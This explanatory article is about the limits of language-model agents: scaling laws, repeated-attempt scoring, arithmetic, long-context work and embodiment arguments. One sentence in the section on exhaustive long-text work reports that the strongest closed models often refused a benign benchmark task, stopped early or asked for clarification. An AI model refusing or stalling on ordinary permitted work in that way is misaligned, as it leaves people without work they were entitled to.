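# Limits of language-model agents: the physical world, zero-error work, and what shrinks with scale

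## What is a language-model agent, and what makes a limit lasting?

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result, and continues until the task ends. The abilities of such agents are very uneven. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers and open since 1859. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days later, the testing company Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which reports tests of leading language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to put a dish into a dishwasher rack, and in 90 attempts five dishes ended up there.

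There is little doubt about the mathematics. Alpöge wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independently written checkers and certified both the statement and the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The weakness also extends beyond physical tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put together 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. All 18 models they tested got some wrong.

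People who expect gaps like these to last tend to point out either that language models have no body or that they generate output by sampling randomly from a probability distribution. Whether either feature limits agents permanently depends on how agents work and on what people mean by "permanently", which varies a lot.

### From next token to agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software turns the prompt into a sequence of integers, each standing for one token in a fixed vocabulary. From that sequence the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

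p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

After "The plate goes in the", for example, "rack" might get a probability of 0.7 and "sink" 0.2, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The number T, called the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favors the top-scoring tokens. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the top one. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents for industrial maintenance, uses that setting to make its agents more deterministic. This removes most of the variation between runs, but if the top-scoring token is wrong, the model makes the same error every time.

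A language model by itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns that text into actions. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools, such as a shell that runs commands. The model then writes either a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder, or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. After each tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one. Every model has a maximum length of text it can handle, called its context window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long.

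The developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The software that supplies the tools, memory and loop is called the harness. The loop gives the model a chance to correct itself, for instance when a failed test returns an error message. But any mistake the model doesn't notice carries into later steps, so errors can compound.

Embodiment means having sensors and actuators through which a system perceives and changes the physical world. A language model has neither on its own, but a harness can supply them, just as it can supply a shell. Artificial Analysis connected its models to a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, which the models controlled by writing and running code. Each model had five practice rounds per task and could carry only the notes and code it wrote into ten scored rounds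 in new rooms. *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test of language models in charge of robots, describes a different arrangement used by robotics companies such as Figure. The language model plans and passes instructions to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Planning may be the lesser part of the work. The roboticist in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that "ordering the steps is the easy part" of a task such as making tea.

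An agent can therefore have a body even if the model it is built on does not. Anyone who argues that agents are limited by the lack of a body needs to specify whether they lack the hardware or the skill to use it, because engineers can add hardware quickly.

### Scale

Scale covers the compute, data and model size that go into training, plus the compute a model uses when it answers. During training, an algorithm goes through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the network so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss measures how far off it still is: the average of −log p for the true next token. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted the loss with power laws in model size, data and compute. The basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

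L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is compute (or data, or model size), L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never crosses, and α is a small positive number. Error falls as a small power of compute.

*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) quotes the curve that Microsoft fitted for the loss L of its model MAI-Base-2, with compute C in arithmetic operations: L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428·(C/10^22)^(−0.177). The part of the loss above the floor of 0.696 is 0.428 at 10^22 operations, 0.285 at 10^23 and 0.189 at 10^24. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of what was left, and removing half takes about fifty times the compute. These returns are poor but very regular, which makes them predictable. Bu and colleagues combined the curve with the training records of much smaller models and 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints, all 3 from the first quarter of its training, and forecast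 its final loss to within 0.3%.

The floor is harder to estimate than the slope. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the same measurements with and without a floor. Without one, the exponent α is 0.044, and halving the loss would take about seven million times the compute. With a floor of about 0.99, α is 0.065, and halving the part of the loss above the floor would take about 43,000 times the compute. In a third fit, which lets the slope change with scale, the exponent falls from 0.115 at small scale to 0.032 at large scale. The 2020 formulas had no floor. A scaling curve is therefore weak evidence on whether progress will stop or just require far more compute, and *From Approximation to Emergence* advises treating it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

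The loss measures how well a model predicts text, and some of the floor probably exists because several next words are often plausible. A model that had reached the floor would still be unsure which word a novelist would choose next. The floor doesn't measure how often the model would fail at a physical task such as carrying plates. Scores on particular tasks need their own curves, which can also be regular. Bu and colleagues fitted one to accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

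Test-time reasoning uses compute on each question, in addition to the compute developers used once to train the model. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so writing more steps applies more computation to the problem without changing the network. On Kelly and colleagues' strictest score, a model must answer correctly on all sixteen attempts at four near-identical versions of a question. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 8.0% without reasoning and 44.7% with high reasoning effort, so testing it only without reasoning would badly underestimate it.

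### Scoring repeated attempts

Because a random draw produces the output, the same agent can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Researchers use three scores to deal with this:

- pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

Testers average each score over the tasks in a benchmark. Suppose two agents attempt each of ten tasks four times. Agent A always solves five of the tasks and never solves the other five. Agent B solves every task half the time.

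| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 94% | 6% |

Agents A and B have the same pass@1 score. A lacks an ability that half of the tasks require, while B can do every task, but none of them reliably.

Current models show both patterns. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 resembles agent B: it solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once and 17.60% every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is closer to agent A. It succeeded in 58.31% of its attempts (pass@1) and solved 46.89% of the tasks every time (pass^20), so most of its successes came on tasks it never failed.

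The right score depends on the work. *τ-bench* (2024), which proposed pass^k, reserves pass@k for tasks like coding, where a good test can identify the one attempt that works, and uses pass^k for tasks like customer service, where every customer needs a right answer. Industrial maintenance is stricter still, and *AssetOpsBench* uses pass^k because plants require consistent behavior and cannot in practice try again. The most extreme case is a zero-error setting, where a single mistake is unacceptable, so the tolerated failure rate is extremely low.

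This explains part of the contrast between the proof and the dishes. A mathematician with a proof checker can throw away any number of failed attempts and needs only one success, while a household needs the dish in the rack every evening. But it can't explain all of the contrast, because five dishes in 90 attempts is a low success rate even when each attempt is judged on its own.

### What "AI cannot do X" can mean

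Someone who says that AI cannot do X may mean that X is impossible in principle. That claim needs an argument, ideally a proof, that covers every system of the kind in question, however large. A record of failures adds little to such an argument, and one success refutes it. The argument also holds only for the system it defines. For example, at any temperature above 0, the formula for token probabilities gives every token some chance, so a model that samples can always produce a wrong one. But that chance might be one in ten or one in a trillion, and the argument covers only the bare model, not an agent whose harness checks the output before acting on it.

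A more modest claim is that X is out of reach of current training methods. This is what a lasting limit usually means. The failure rate levels off above what the task tolerates, and more scale of the present kind does not lower it. Because the claim is about a trend, establishing it takes results from a series of models at increasing scale, not just many failures by one model, and preferably a reason why the curve should flatten where it does. Special training that doesn't help is also evidence. *Butter-Bench* found that models with extra training in reasoning about the physical world scored no better on its robot tasks, which supports the claim, though only for the models of 2025 and on one benchmark. Improvement between generations counts against it. On a set of robot-control tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the company's older model Opus 4 scored 0.115 and its Mythos Preview 0.389.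 Even a well-supported claim of this kind stops applying when someone invents a new method. And if the failure rate is still falling, but halving it again would take a million times the compute, planners can treat it as roughly flat.

The claim that a language model can't do X often means only that none has done it yet. Supporting even that claim takes a dated, fair trial of the best current model, with good elicitation (the prompts, tools and reasoning budget that bring out its best performance). In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't resolve the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* added that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago." Neither said that AI would never prove the hypothesis, and AI did prove it within three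 months.

In one more case, the model can do X, but not reliably enough. Anthropic's team writes that a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training can "on a good run" pick a plate off a counter and set it on a stove. One good run is enough for a demonstration, but a kitchen that tolerates one broken plate in a thousand needs a failure rate below that, measured with pass^k over many trials rather than judged from the best video. Whether such a limit lasts depends on the tolerance as much as on the model. A failure rate that starts at 5% and halves with every generation falls below one in a million after sixteen generations, but never reaches zero.

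An agent may also meet the requirement without anyone being able to show it. Twenty successes in twenty attempts don't establish a low failure rate, because an agent that fails 14% of the time would still have such a run about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million attempts would take about three million attempts in a row without a failure.

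## Which limits have already closed?

A good way to judge whether a current weakness will last is to look at weaknesses that researchers considered structural a few years ago. Arithmetic and long texts are two well-documented examples. In 2023, language models often got three-digit multiplications wrong and missed facts in the middle of long documents, and researchers had serious arguments that the models' design was to blame. Both gaps have since mostly closed. In both areas, models still have trouble with long, repetitive work in which every small step has to be right.

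### Arithmetic up to 2023

Early language models' accuracy at arithmetic fell steeply as the problems got longer, though those results are now out of date. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports ten arithmetic tests, of 2,000 problems each, on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The prompt contained a few solved examples, and the model had to write the exact answer.

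| Task | GPT-3's accuracy, 2020 |
|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 100% |
| 3-digit addition | 80.2% |
| 4-digit addition | 25–26% |
| 5-digit addition | 9–10% |
| 2-digit multiplication | 29.2% |

GPT-3 did more than recall sums from its training data. A search of that data for the test's 2,000 three-digit additions found only 17. Its wrong answers often lacked a carry, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. Accuracy also depended heavily on model size. The next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time.

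Three years later, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested the models of early 2023 on multiplying two three-digit numbers. ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4%, a figure that *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) quotes from this paper.

Dziri and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness by training GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million solved multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in the training set, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Training on worked-out steps gave the same result. They also continued training long after accuracy had stopped improving, spending $50,000 on one run, and saw no change. They attributed the failures to the models matching patterns from the training data rather than learning the procedure. They wrote that generating one token after another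 was a "fundamental challenge" that step-by-step instructions could not resolve. But elsewhere they limited the claim to models "out-of-the-box" and invited groups with more compute to push further.

*What can LLMs never do?*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, similarly argues that "inference is always a single pass", so a model can't stop, revisit an earlier answer and continue from there. The essay also includes a warning against such arguments. After the programmer Victor Taelin announced that GPTs would never solve a certain puzzle of his and offered $10,000 for a counterexample, someone claimed the money within a day.

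### Why a product is hard to write down directly

Some arithmetic errors start with how software splits numbers into tokens before the network processes them. *Tokenization counts* (2024) explains that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, and that longer numbers are split into threes from the left. The number 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 is worth 1,230,000 in the first number and 12,300 in the second, so the model can't determine a digit's place value without the number's length. Meta's Llama 3.1 has the same problem, according to *IGC* (2025). Adding commas makes the software group digits from the right, and that change alone greatly improved accuracy in the 2024 tests.

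Traces of this remained in later models. Bie, Dick and colleagues found in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, the most common shift was exactly three places.

Tokenization can't be the main cause, though. Dziri and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million examples with one token per digit, and it still failed on three-digit multiplication.

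The bigger handicap is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. The stack is the same whether the next token is "the" or the first digit of a product. Long multiplication of 738 × 496, column by column, shows what has to fit into it:

| Column | Products of digits | Total with carry | Write | Carry |
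|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8×6 = 48 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| Tens | 3×6 + 8×9 = 90 | 94 | 4 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 7×6 + 3×9 + 8×4 = 101 | 110 | 0 | 11 |
| Thousands | 7×9 + 3×4 = 75 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| Ten thousands | 7×4 = 28 | 36 | 36 | |

The answer is 366,048. Computing it takes nine products of digits, five column totals and four carries, or 18 intermediate numbers. A person with a pencil writes these down, working from right to left. A model that has to answer directly writes from left to right, so it starts with the 3, or with 366 if its tokens hold three digits. Even the first digit depends on a carry, because the answer would begin with a 2 without the 8 from the thousands column. The model therefore has to do most of the work in one pass through its layers, before it writes anything. The number of digit products grows with the square of the numbers' length, from 9 here to 16 for two four-digit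 numbers and 400 for two twenty-digit numbers, while the number of layers stays the same.

Experiments fit this account. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models the same multiplications as text, images and audio. The models read the digits with more than 99% accuracy in every format, so misreading does not explain their wrong answers. Their accuracy on the products fell as the problems required more work, measured as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. Accuracy was often close to zero once that measure passed 100, roughly the level of two five-digit numbers.

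*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small network, with about 10.6 million parameters, that learned to split 983 × 43 into pieces such as 900 × 40 and 80 × 3. It got the small products and the zeros right, and it could add two numbers almost perfectly. But its training format required it to add as many as nine pieces in one step. It failed at that step and scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication.

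### Was the architecture to blame?

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that this limit comes from standard training rather than from transformers themselves. According to University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, networks of 2 to 12 layers all got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right with standard training, so adding layers did not help. The researchers then added a second training signal that pushed the network to keep track of running sums internally. The university reports that the two-layer network, which had failed completely, now reached 99% without copying worked-out solutions, so it had been capable of holding the intermediate results.

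*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and argues that multiplication looked hard because researchers laid the digits out in a single line, as text requires. On a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. The result weakens the idea that multiplication itself requires keeping track of distant digits, but it doesn't show that language models can multiply, because the network is not a language model.

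In 2026, researchers were still attributing models' failures to their architecture. Patil and colleagues asked seven models to add up a growing number of single-digit products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. All seven answered perfectly up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters failed at the same point as Qwen3 with 235 billion, and Patil and colleagues called this "a hard architectural constraint".

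A failure point that doesn't move with a thirtyfold increase in size is evidence only about models with broadly similar training. The models tested were smaller or older ones, such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. By October 2026 the strongest models were multiplying twenty-digit numbers without error, which takes up to 400 single-digit products if they use long multiplication. These newer models appear to still be transformers that write one token at a time, and nothing in their results suggests that they needed a new architecture.

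### What the three remedies contributed

Written-out reasoning moves the intermediate results from the network into the text. Once the model has written "8×6 = 48, write 8, carry 4", it can look those numbers up later, and each pass through the layers has to compute only one small step. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) gave GPT-3 worked examples of digit-by-digit addition and tested it on numbers of up to 30 digits. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that worked examples raised accuracy on small multiplications, but the benefit disappeared as the problems grew. The models were still not good enough at producing the intermediate results.

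Models learned much of that skill through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The developer has the model write many attempts at a problem with a known answer, checks the final answers automatically, and adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct steps. Models learn to calculate in many small steps because attempts that skip steps fail more often. Arithmetic suits the method well because a program can generate endless problems and check every answer.

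OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early model of this kind. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng told AIhub that o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled with four. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), consists of seven multiplications, the hardest with two nine-digit numbers. In May 2025, the best models solved six, and no model solved the last. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven right in all five attempts.

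The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The 2025 test compared the nine-digit answers with a value that JavaScript had rounded, so it would have marked a correct answer wrong. sanand0 fixed the value for the 2026 run but did not retest the older models.

Calling code takes the calculation out of the network. A line of Python multiplies integers of any practical length exactly, and an agent with a shell can always run one. The model still has to decide to use the tool, pass it the right numbers and copy the result. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution on sums of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell far below 100% in every setup they tried except the one with code execution, which still made some mistakes because the model either didn't call the tool or miscopied the output.

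Written-out steps and reinforcement learning made the models themselves better at arithmetic, while code made their own ability matter less. Calling code was already enough years ago for someone who only needed the right product, and the 2022 experiments included a version in which GPT-3 called small programs. The improvement in the models is more informative about whether language models face a lasting limit, because many tasks can't be reduced to a line of Python.

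### Arithmetic in late 2026

Whether arithmetic still counts as a weakness in 2026 depends heavily on how testers ask. In a study from February, Bie and colleagues asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and to "write just the answer". GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. In most of the errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers or got a carry wrong in a column where the digits add up to exactly 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues judged that scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem.

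*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, October 2026) gave newer models up to 32,768 tokens for each of 220 problems, which were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made mistakes only on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits, which made up 40 of the problems. GPT-6.1 Sol got 37 of those 40 right, and Gemini 4 Argon got 27.

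The two studies used different models and different instructions, so their results don't show a trend. But the October test is a fairer measure of what models can do, because it let them work out the answer, as almost anyone who needs a correct 50-digit sum would. In that test, the strongest models no longer had trouble with the kind of multiplication that GPT-4 failed at in 2023, though they still occasionally got very long sums wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones, so a user would have had no warning.

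Small language models still often get multiplication wrong under the old conditions, when they must answer immediately without any working. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models this way. The best got 60.8% right over 16,991 problems, none larger than three digits by four. On pairs of three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B was right 26.5% of the time and Google's Gemma 4 E2B 2.6%. The wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B were off by only 1.1% on average. A small network answering in one go can estimate a product quite well, but often can't get every digit right.

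At the other extreme, Mohsenvand removed the remaining errors with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters. His system lays a problem out on a grid and shows the model a picture of three cells at a time. The model outputs a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. Ordinary software writes these down and moves to the next cells, and nothing else passes from one step to the next. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 takes 56 such steps. Since only 2,446 different pictures can occur, Mohsenvand could test the model on all of them. It handled 12 correctly before extra training and all 2,446 afterwards.

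He also proved in Lean that a model that is right on every picture is right on numbers of any length, provided the surrounding software is correct. The system solved all 220 problems. It is slower than a calculator and less suited to the job, taking about seven seconds on a laptop to do a division to ten decimal places. But it shows that a neural network can carry out a long calculation with a guarantee of no errors if the task breaks down into a limited number of cases. A second theorem shows that for ordinary written-out reasoning, where each step also reads the steps before it, no finite set of tests can guarantee that longer problems will be solved correctly.

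Models improved even faster at mathematics beyond arithmetic. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score on it rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). On Tier 4, the hardest part, the best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the tier.

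Models reached research mathematics while they were still making mistakes in long additions. This was possible because few proofs contain a 1,000-digit sum, and a mathematician who needed one would use a computer. A system can therefore do advanced work before it masters an elementary skill, so failures at arithmetic are weak evidence for forecasting a ceiling on mathematics.

### Finding a fact in a long text

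A model's usable context is the longest input with which it still does a given task well. This is often much shorter than the context window its developer advertises, and it varies by task.

The best-known early evidence is from 2023 and is now out of date. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question along with 10 to 30 documents, one of which contained the answer. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the right document came first, about 63% when it came last and about 54% when it was in the middle. With no documents, it answered about 56% correctly, so it did slightly worse with the answer in the middle of 20 documents than with no documents to read.

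There was a plausible structural explanation. Transformers move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, which takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose that one of N tokens matters and that its score is higher than every other token's by s. Its weight is then

w = e^s / (e^s + N − 1)

With s = 5, the important token gets a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens but only 0.0015 among 100,000. *What can LLMs never do?* concluded more generally that attention "isn't precise enough for many problems".

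The same formula shows why this limit could be overcome. With s = 15, the weight is 0.97 even among 100,000 tokens, and training can change s. The formula simplifies a great deal, since a real model combines many attention operations over many layers, but it shows that the architecture does not make dilution inevitable at the lengths people use. Developers trained models on longer texts and changed how the networks represent position, and retrieval improved quickly.

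The usual measure of this was the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. When Greg Kamradt ran it on GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, the model began to miss the sentence in texts longer than about 73,000 tokens, well below its advertised limit of 128,000. In early 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99% of the hidden sentences in texts of up to a million tokens.

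A sentence about sandwiches is easy to spot in a collection of essays on start-ups, so researchers built harder tests. RULER, from 2024, hides several needles and also asks models to follow chains of variables or count words across the text. All the models it tested were advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half still did well at that length. MRCR fills a long conversation with near-identical requests and asks for one particular reply, such as the third poem on the same subject. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a version with eight near-identical requests in a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for its earlier Sonnet 4.5.

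Finding a single distinctive fact in a long text is largely solved. In early 2026, models still sometimes failed to pick the right item out of eight near-copies in a million tokens, but scores were rising fast, and Anthropic has released several newer models since.

### Working through all of it

Much real work requires more than finding something. An agent that checks 20,000 invoices against purchase orders has to read each line, apply the right terms and update the right entry, without skipping any. Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, built a test for this kind of work at the chip company Nvidia. The output has to be about as long as the input, and each piece of it is simple. There are four tasks:

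- **Arithmetic:** work out every line of a long list, so that "4+8-3+2" becomes "4+8-3+2=11".
- **Sorting:** put the codes on each line in order.
- **Lookup:** replace short keys on each line with the words that a list at the top assigns to them.
- **Tables:** rearrange the rows and columns of a table, or replace the contents of its cells.

Each task has four levels of difficulty and six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of input and output combined. The first three tasks also have three formats, in which the lines are numbered in order, numbered but shuffled, or unnumbered. Without numbers, the model has to keep track of its place unaided. The table task has three variants of its own. With five samples of each combination, each model is tested on 1,440 documents, 240 at each length. A line or cell counts only if it is exactly right.

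Seven models completed the whole test. All are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Accuracy fell by an average of 62.8% in relative terms between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Accuracy at 4,000 tokens | Accuracy at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.909 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.883 | 0.441 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.711 | 0.138 |
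| Falcon-H1 34B | 0.719 | 0.036 |

An eighth model, Olmo 3.1, could only be tested up to 32,000 tokens because of its shorter context window, and its score had fallen from 0.419 to 0.083 by that length.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was the best model at every length, but its accuracy varied widely between tasks. At 128,000 tokens, it got 96.1% of the arithmetic right but only 26.2% of the table work. Documents with no mistakes were rarer than the average scores suggest. At the longest setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 240 documents without a mistake (17.1%), Qwen3.5 122B completed 11, Qwen3.5 35B completed 2, and the other four models completed none.

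The errors suggest that the models understood what to do but lost their place. In the sorting task, they often produced a list that was correctly sorted but contained the wrong codes. Removing the line numbers lowered accuracy by 64.3% in sorting and 66.4% in lookup, compared with 16.2% in arithmetic. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because without numbers a single skipped line puts every later line out of position. This scoring is reasonable, since a shifted ledger would be a problem in accounting too, but it can make a model look worse at the individual steps than it is.

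Willette and colleagues left the strongest closed models out of the comparison because those models often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification in trial runs. The tests also ran with reasoning switched off. Every prompt included an instruction not to think, and the logs contain no reasoning tokens. That probably matters a lot, since reasoning made a large difference to one model even on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The models also had no tools, and an agent with a shell could do most of these exercises perfectly with a short script. The test is most relevant to work that no script can do, such as reading 2,000 customer complaints and deciding what each one is about.

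The closest evidence for closed models comes from Mohsenvand's long additions. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers is also a long series of trivial steps that the model must complete without losing its place, and the best models of October 2026 sometimes failed at it even when they had tokens left. This failure is similar in kind to a score of 0.554, but much milder. Exhaustive work over a long text remains unsolved for open-weight models working without reasoning or tools. The remaining gap is probably much smaller for the strongest agents, though nobody has measured it on this test.

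Better organization also closes some of the gap. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering every record, saving the output in numbered chunks and splitting long jobs into small ones. A harness can do all three without changing the model. An agent that handles 20,000 invoices in batches of 50 never works at the lengths where accuracy collapsed, but all 400 batches must still be correct.

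## Why might having no body be a lasting limit?

Models improved at arithmetic and long documents without having bodies, because both kinds of task consist entirely of text. People who expect physical tasks to be different make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a system needs a body to understand what it reads and writes, which would mean that something is missing even from a model's proofs and essays. The second is that a system needs physical practice to act well in the physical world, which would allow a model to be an excellent mathematician and still be bad at handling plates. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against the first claim, at least if finding such a proof takes understanding, but it isn't evidence about the second.

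The argument from meaning is about understanding. The arguments from evolution, training data and touch are about skill.

### Words defined by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters. A codebreaker might still manage it, because they already know another language and the world it describes. Someone learning a first language this way would have nothing to start from. Harnad thought a program that manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position as the first-language learner, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

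His solution was to connect some words directly to the senses. A system that can recognize horses and stripes by sight can define a zebra as a horse with stripes, and then recognize the first zebra it sees. Only a basic set of words needs this direct connection, because the others get their meaning from definitions.

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in their octopus test, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes. In the test, an octopus listens in on messages between two people and learns to predict their replies, but it has never seen anything they write about. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, even in principle, however large it gets. Their argument assumes that meaning requires a connection to something outside language and that training on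 text doesn't provide one.

*Understanding AI* (2024) rejects the second premise. It argues that large amounts of text mirror the world, so language models already understand language in an elementary sense. Developers have also made the premise less relevant by training models on images and video. A network that connects pictures of horses to the word "horse" is close to what Harnad proposed in 1990, when he suggested using neural networks to make such connections. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* points out that it is still unclear how thoroughly current models combine pictures with words. Tools also connect agents to the world, since an agent that runs a program and gets an error message receives information that wasn't in its training text.

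In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) maintains that ChatGPT doesn't understand, though he admits to being surprised by what it can do. He thinks it benefits from the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, who had seen the things they wrote about. He also distinguishes the ability to do things with language from the feeling of understanding, and says GPT-4 has the ability to an astounding extent but lacks the feeling.

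In this form, the argument has no implications for how well a model will do on text tasks. Even if a model could prove any theorem, Harnad could consistently deny that it understood the proof. Earlier, people did make a prediction about performance, which was that a machine would need experience of the world to become good at language at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that everyone had expected this and that language models turned out not to need such experience.

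### Dreyfus on bodily skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also made testable claims. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he writes that people learning to drive or dance first follow rules slowly and consciously, then "transfer control to the body" and become faster and more flexible. He thought recognizing patterns was a bodily skill too. Listeners, for example, hear the same sound wave as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect, so they grasp the whole before the parts. He argued that a computer had to start with the parts and combine them by explicit rules. He concluded that a machine that could type up anyone's dictation was unlikely, and that nobody knew how to begin building one.

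Dictation software now works well without a body. Dreyfus was right that explicit rules wouldn't be enough, but wrong that computers could only follow such rules. Engineers trained neural networks on recordings and matching text, and the networks learned to use context. Dreyfus later described human skills as dispositions to respond to situations, not as representations stored in the mind. That is a reasonable description of a trained network too. *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of a later edition of his book, also objects that the failure of all existing computers doesn't show that no computer could succeed.

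Dreyfus's account of driving and dancing may still be correct, but its extension to perception and language failed. Even he saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't use suitable components to build an artificial agent with a body.

### Signals from inside the body

A recent version of the argument, from Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), concerns the body's internal signals. Their paper, *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, published in *Neuron* in 2026, distinguishes external embodiment (interacting with the world) from internal embodiment (tracking one's own state, such as hunger or temperature). Robotics research deals with the external kind. According to the paper, nobody has applied the internal kind, in the biological sense, to language models that also process images.

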